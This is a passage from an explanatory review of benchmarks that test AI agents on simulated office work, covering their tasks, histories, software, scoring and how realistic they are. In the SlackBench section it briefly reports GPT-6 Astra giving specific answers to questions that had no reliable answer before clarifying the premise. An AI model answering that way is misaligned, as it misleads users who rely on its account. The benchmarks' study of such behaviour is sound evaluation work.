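The harder versions lowered every score but didn't restore that difference. The four agents finished within 10 points (five tasks) of one another, and DeepSeek 3.1 came within one task of Claude. Each agent had only one run, and Keren and colleagues used Claude and Gemini as targets while making the tasks harder, which may have lowered those two scores more. Separation was better on τ²-bench, so the method doesn't always have this problem. Still, a builder who looks only at the average score could assume that a benchmark that became harder for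 every agent also distinguishes them better.

A builder could easily add decoys to an office task. In the task about Dana's raise, the builder could put a second Dana in the salary spreadsheet and have Bob mention the right Dana's department in the chat. An agent that stopped at the first matching name might then change the wrong salary. But if the dialogue generator left out the department, even a careful agent would have to guess, and the pass rate would fall because the task was broken.

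## How close do the simulated workflows come to real office work?

OdysseyBench's requests are its most realistic part: they are short, general and dependent on earlier conversation. Its files, conversation history, software and task length are much less realistic. Several benchmarks from 2026 improve on one or two of these, but there is little direct evidence of how closely any of them resembles real office work.

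### OdysseyBench, part by part

A manager who writes "make the pay change we discussed" expects an assistant to know the details, so hiding them in earlier chat is a sensible way to imitate a real request. The details are less realistic because, to keep the scoring fair, Wang and colleagues have the user state exact file names, times and event titles in advance. The chat is also supposed to include everything the agent needs, so the agent should never have to choose a file name, ask the user a question or report that something is missing.

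Each task probably comes with few files, so an agent looking for the salary spreadsheet is unlikely to come across last year's version or a copy a colleague has edited.

The conversation history is the least realistic part. It includes only the user and the assistant, so no colleague adds or contradicts anything. In the example of Dana's raise, the assistant promises on day 1 to update the spreadsheet, and Bob chats for three more days without noticing that the assistant hasn't done it. The history has hundreds of messages, most of them small talk, for one small task.

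The chat is also tidier than real office conversation because its list of facts is fixed from the start and no rule calls for a later message to change one. Wang and colleagues nonetheless say that their dialogues capture the "gradual evolution of user requirements". In a real office, Bob might set the meeting for 14:00, move it to 15:00 two days later, and then mention a different meeting at 14:00. OdysseyBench only requires an agent to find the time, but here it would also have to work out which time still applied.

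Wang and colleagues say that the verifier in HomerAgents+ assesses how realistic the dialogue is, but none of its published criteria covers whether a person would write such messages. The human annotators checked for completeness, appropriateness and logical coherence.

The software's limits rule out some ordinary office habits. An agent can update a spreadsheet but can't send it to anyone, because the software doesn't support email attachments. It also has no drafts, so the agent can't leave a delicate reply for Bob to approve. Wang and colleagues don't describe any way for a coworker to answer an email or edit a file during a run.

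They don't report how long the tasks take people, but someone who already knew the details could probably change Dana's salary and book the meeting in a few minutes.

### Tasks taken from people and documents

A builder can also collect workflows instead of having a model invent them. OSWorld 2.0 relies mainly on trained annotators, and OmegaUse-OfficeVal relies on requests from office workers. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) draws on documentation and tutorials for 11 desktop applications.

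| | OSWorld 2.0 | OmegaUse-OfficeVal | DeskCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | June 2026 | July 2026 | June 2026 |
| Tasks | 108 | 100 | 538 |
| Length | Median of 1.6 human hours | Mean of 2.32 human hours | Over 50 agent steps at the hardest level |
| Best reported result at release | 20.6% of tasks completed (Claude Opus 4.8) | 17.91 points out of 100 (GLM-5.2) | 33.8% of standard tasks (Kimi K2.6), 27.6% of interactive tasks (GPT-5.4) |

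In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, searches an email account for receipts and a bank account for charges, and takes the employee's details from an old report. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes the claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting. A language model plays the user and answers only from facts prepared for that task.

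The simulated workflows are much closer to the untidiness of office work than a fixed list of facts would be. Of the 108 tasks, 39 include conflicting or outdated information, though only 10 change during the run and only 6 test whether the agent asks the user for help.

Most of the workflows in *OSWorld 2.0* are what informed outsiders considered realistic, because the annotators who wrote most of the tasks weren't necessarily experts in the work. They learned each field from YouTube tutorials, official documentation and the software itself, then took ideas from Reddit discussions, tutorials and their own jobs. *OSWorld 2.0* also used interviews with practitioners, which produced good tasks but cost too much to do widely. Questionnaires yielded few usable tasks because people found it hard to judge how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions.

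The best agent at release, Claude Opus 4.8, completed about a fifth of the tasks at roughly $72 each. In the team's analysis of task length, no model completed a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

These scores also depend on how the agent is organised. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same underlying model in three separate roles, to choose each subtask, carry it out and inspect the result. With this arrangement, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 8.3% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% in the original tests. On a subset of 34 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 20.0% to 34.3%, a gain of about five tasks. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

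OmegaUse-OfficeVal draws most directly on real requests. Zhou and colleagues kept the office workers' colloquial wording where they could, but they couldn't use the original files for privacy reasons. Language models helped rebuild the files from samples, and annotators then corrected repeated paragraphs, inconsistent details and misplaced pictures.

Experts also removed subjective requirements that nobody could grade reliably. OdysseyBench makes the same compromise: in both cases, the grading method determines how much of a real request remains. If a client asked for a presentation with the new sales figures and a more persuasive opening, the benchmark task would probably keep the figures but drop the persuasive opening.

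Zhou and colleagues give a file points only if it passes every usability check, such as whether it opens and can be edited. The file then gains points for completed requirements and loses points for damage. People scored only 27.79 out of 100, even though this figure counts the best of at least two human submissions for each task. On 29% of the tasks, even the best submission scored zero. Either the recruited workers often did unusable work, or the checks are stricter than most employers would be. If the checks are too strict, the score may be a poor guide to whether a client would accept the work, even when the request is realistic.

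Zhou and colleagues also price each task. Practitioners supplied prices for about 20% of the tasks, and experts estimated the rest. The mean price is $6.86, or about $3 per hour of work. GLM-5.2 has the highest average score, but Qwen3.7-Plus leads when tasks are weighted by price or by the time they take people.

Tutorials and documentation are easier to collect than workers' requests, but they may be a poorer guide to daily work. OSWorld 2.0 found that public material mostly consists of introductory lessons and isolated problems, because companies seldom publish complete workflows. Wang, Xiong and colleagues tried to address this by looking for professional workflows in their 224 sources and turning each into a task with its own files and a finished product to deliver. Much of this work is creative, such as editing video or building 3D scenes, so it is less representative of ordinary clerical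 jobs.

DeskCraft's 152 interactive tasks are more relevant to office work. The user can send a new message when the agent asks a question, after a set number of steps, or once the agent says it has finished. This lets the user reject or revise finished work, which never happens in OdysseyBench. But the messages follow a script, so an interruption comes after the set number of steps regardless of what is on the screen, and the next instruction arrives even if the agent hasn't completed the last one.

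### Simulating the rest of the office

Other projects try to reproduce the surroundings of office work. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, creates 1,000 simulated computers for imaginary workers. A model expands a short description of a person into a detailed profile, then plans that person's folders and files, including which files are based on others. It creates the source files first so that later ones can build on them.

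These computers hold an average of 112 files before the simulated work begins. One belongs to an invented financial adviser in Denver and contains a PDF of investment forecasts, a spreadsheet compiled from the PDF, and successive versions of a portfolio model. An agent working on it has to decide which version is current, which is probably seldom necessary in OdysseyBench's small folders.

A "setup agent" then writes goals meant to take the worker about a month and invents five or more colleagues, clients and other contacts. Some have private files, and one of the adviser's colleagues deliberately gets units wrong. A "work agent" plays the worker and takes an average of 2,272 turns and 8.6 hours to simulate the month. Ge and colleagues don't report timing people on the same goals, so the month is an estimate.

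The simulation is weaker where work happens outside files and messages. The adviser's log describes an hour-long client call in detail. But Ge and colleagues describe only messages and shared files as ways to reach the simulated people, so the agent apparently made up at least part of the call.

EmailBench is smaller but connects its records more explicitly. Senders also appear in the contacts and as meeting guests, and projects discussed by email have matching tasks and appointments. Singh and colleagues took the themes from the emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, without copying any messages. The mailbox holds only 65 messages, though, so an agent can read all of them, which few office workers could do with their own mailboxes.

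Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest pass rate on EmailBench, but that rate was only 33.5%, even though 99.7% of its calls to the software ran without an error. It passed 8 of 9 tasks about folders but only 2 of 12 that involved changing the calendar.

Benchmark builders can get a realistic conversation history by having people do real work and keeping the messages. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) had people lead research projects in Slack, a workplace chat program, with coding agents as their assistants. Many of the messages therefore refer to real code and experiments. People wrote 35.0% of the roughly 3,000 messages and substantially rewrote another 35.2%.

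The resulting history is about 790,000 tokens, roughly 150 times the average conversation in OdysseyBench-Neo. It includes plans that nobody carried out and statements that later messages contradict. Agents answer 140 questions about it but don't do any of the projects' work. For 48 of the questions, the correct response is to explain why there is no reliable answer, for example because the question asks for results from a test that the team never ran. On 25% of these, GPT-6 Astra gave a specific answer first and only later made clear that this answer rested on a different premise. OdysseyBench was meant to always include the answer, so it can't show whether an agent would invent one.

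| Agent | Overall score on SlackBench |
|---|---|
| Three researchers, allowed to use AI tools | 84.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 80.25% |
| Muse Wonder | 73.74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73.67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.48% |

The 95% confidence interval for the human score is 77% to 92%, and the best agent already scores within that range. The main challenge that the dialogues add in OdysseyBench is finding scattered facts, which may soon be a small part of what makes office work hard for agents.

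*π-BENCH* (2026) focuses on what users leave unsaid. It has five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, with 20 sessions each. Its tasks come from experts' work routines, and files carry over between sessions. Each request omits preferences and constraints that an agent could infer from earlier work or discover by asking. For example, a request might omit a file-naming convention that the user settled on weeks earlier.

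That example suggests an alternative to the exact file names that users specify in OdysseyBench. If an earlier session established a naming convention, the checker can still require one particular name without the user having to state it.

π-Bench scores an agent's initiative separately from its finished work. The proactivity score is

(requirements met without being told + requirements the agent asked about) / all hidden requirements

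If a task has ten hidden requirements and the agent meets four unprompted, asks about three and has to be told the other three, it scores 70%. GPT-5.4 averaged 67.0% on this measure and 65.6% on the finished work, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 65.5% and 67.6%. Asking about a requirement counts as much as meeting it unprompted, so an agent that asks the user about everything can score as well as one that looked up the answers. The simulated user also tells the agent about any requirement it overlooks, whereas a real user might not notice the omission until a client complained.

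Agents in OdysseyBench have just one job at a time, which is rare for office workers. *CORPGEN* (Jaye, Boachie Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more than 45 interleaved tasks, with dependencies between them and changing priorities. As the load rose from 25% to 100%, ordinary agents' completion rate fell from 16.7% to 8.7%. CorpGen's own agents are simulated employees with lasting identities, daily schedules and several forms of memory. They completed up to 15.2% of the work, compared with 4.3% for ordinary agents. The tests used office tasks from OSWorld, so they add realism mainly through the workload.

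### Evidence of realism

The simplest test is to ask people whether the tasks seem realistic. AgentSynth's reviewers found most of a sample realistic, and three senior experts had to agree that each OmegaUse-OfficeVal task matched the language and file formats of a real office. These judgments can exclude absurd tasks, but reviewers may rate any plausible task as realistic. A stricter test would mix generated requests with real ones and ask office workers to tell them apart. None of the papers on these benchmarks describes such a test, and OdysseyBench reports no human ratings of realism.

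A builder could also compare the tasks with records of what people do at work. Singh and colleagues came closest to this when they chose EmailBench's initial topics partly from records of what users had asked a prototype assistant to do. They later added scenarios to cover the prototype's failures and neglected functions, so the final mix may not match what users ask for. OSWorld 2.0 links its tasks to occupations and estimates the total earnings of those occupations. This shows that the occupations matter economically, but not that people in them do these particular tasks.

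A builder could ask office workers for permission to study a month of their requests and count how many involve an attachment, a changed instruction or a third person. No task in OdysseyBench can require sending an attachment, so even a rough count would show how much work the benchmark leaves out.

An unrealistic simulation could still be useful if agents ranked in the same order on it as they do in real work. None of these projects compares its rankings with agents' performance in a real office, but some results allow comparisons between benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues tested three versions of an agent based on Kimi K2.6 on both their own tasks and OSWorld's short office tasks.

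| What the agent could do | OSWorld office tasks | OmegaUse-OfficeVal |
|---|---|---|
| Use the screen and write code | 77.58 | 13.77 |
| Use the screen only | 68.90 | 0.78 |
| Write code only | 55.62 | 14.41 |

The version that could only use the screen did well on the short tasks but almost completely failed on the long ones. A company that chose an agent based on the short tasks could end up with one that does longer work badly. The two benchmarks also use different scoring methods, which may explain part of the reversal.

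Three models appear in the original tests of both OSWorld 2.0 and OmegaUse-OfficeVal. Of these, Qwen 3.7-Plus scored lowest on OSWorld 2.0 (2.8%, against 4.6% for both Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3) but highest on OmegaUse-OfficeVal. This is weak evidence that the two benchmarks rank models differently, because the gap on OSWorld 2.0 is only about two tasks and Qwen's extended reasoning was turned off for that test.

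OdysseyBench and EmailBench have only two tested models in common, o3 and GPT-5. On both benchmarks o3 did better than GPT-5, but on EmailBench it passed only three more of the 206 scenarios.

Li, Mao and colleagues tested the realism of their software more directly by giving four agents the same questions twice, once with their imitation of Slack's tools and once with the official ones. Scores were higher with the official tools in seven of eight comparisons and equal in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 46.67% of search questions correctly with the imitation and 57.78% with the official tools, which moved it from joint last to joint first. On questions with no reliable answer, the agents' order stayed the same. Even a careful imitation can therefore change a ranking, although Sonnet's gain probably amounts to about five questions. A similar test of OdysseyBench could repeat some of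 its tasks in ordinary email and calendar software.

Ge and colleagues offer more indirect evidence. They had a model turn the lessons from 900 simulated months into written advice for each occupation, then gave the advice to an agent working on GDPVal, a benchmark of 220 professional tasks. An LLM judge preferred the agent's work with the advice on 105 tasks and without it on 67, so lessons from the simulation did help with work outside it. But much of the advice is general, such as keeping a figure consistent across documents, and a model might have written it without any simulation. Ge and colleagues didn't test advice written that way, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from realistic simulated offices.
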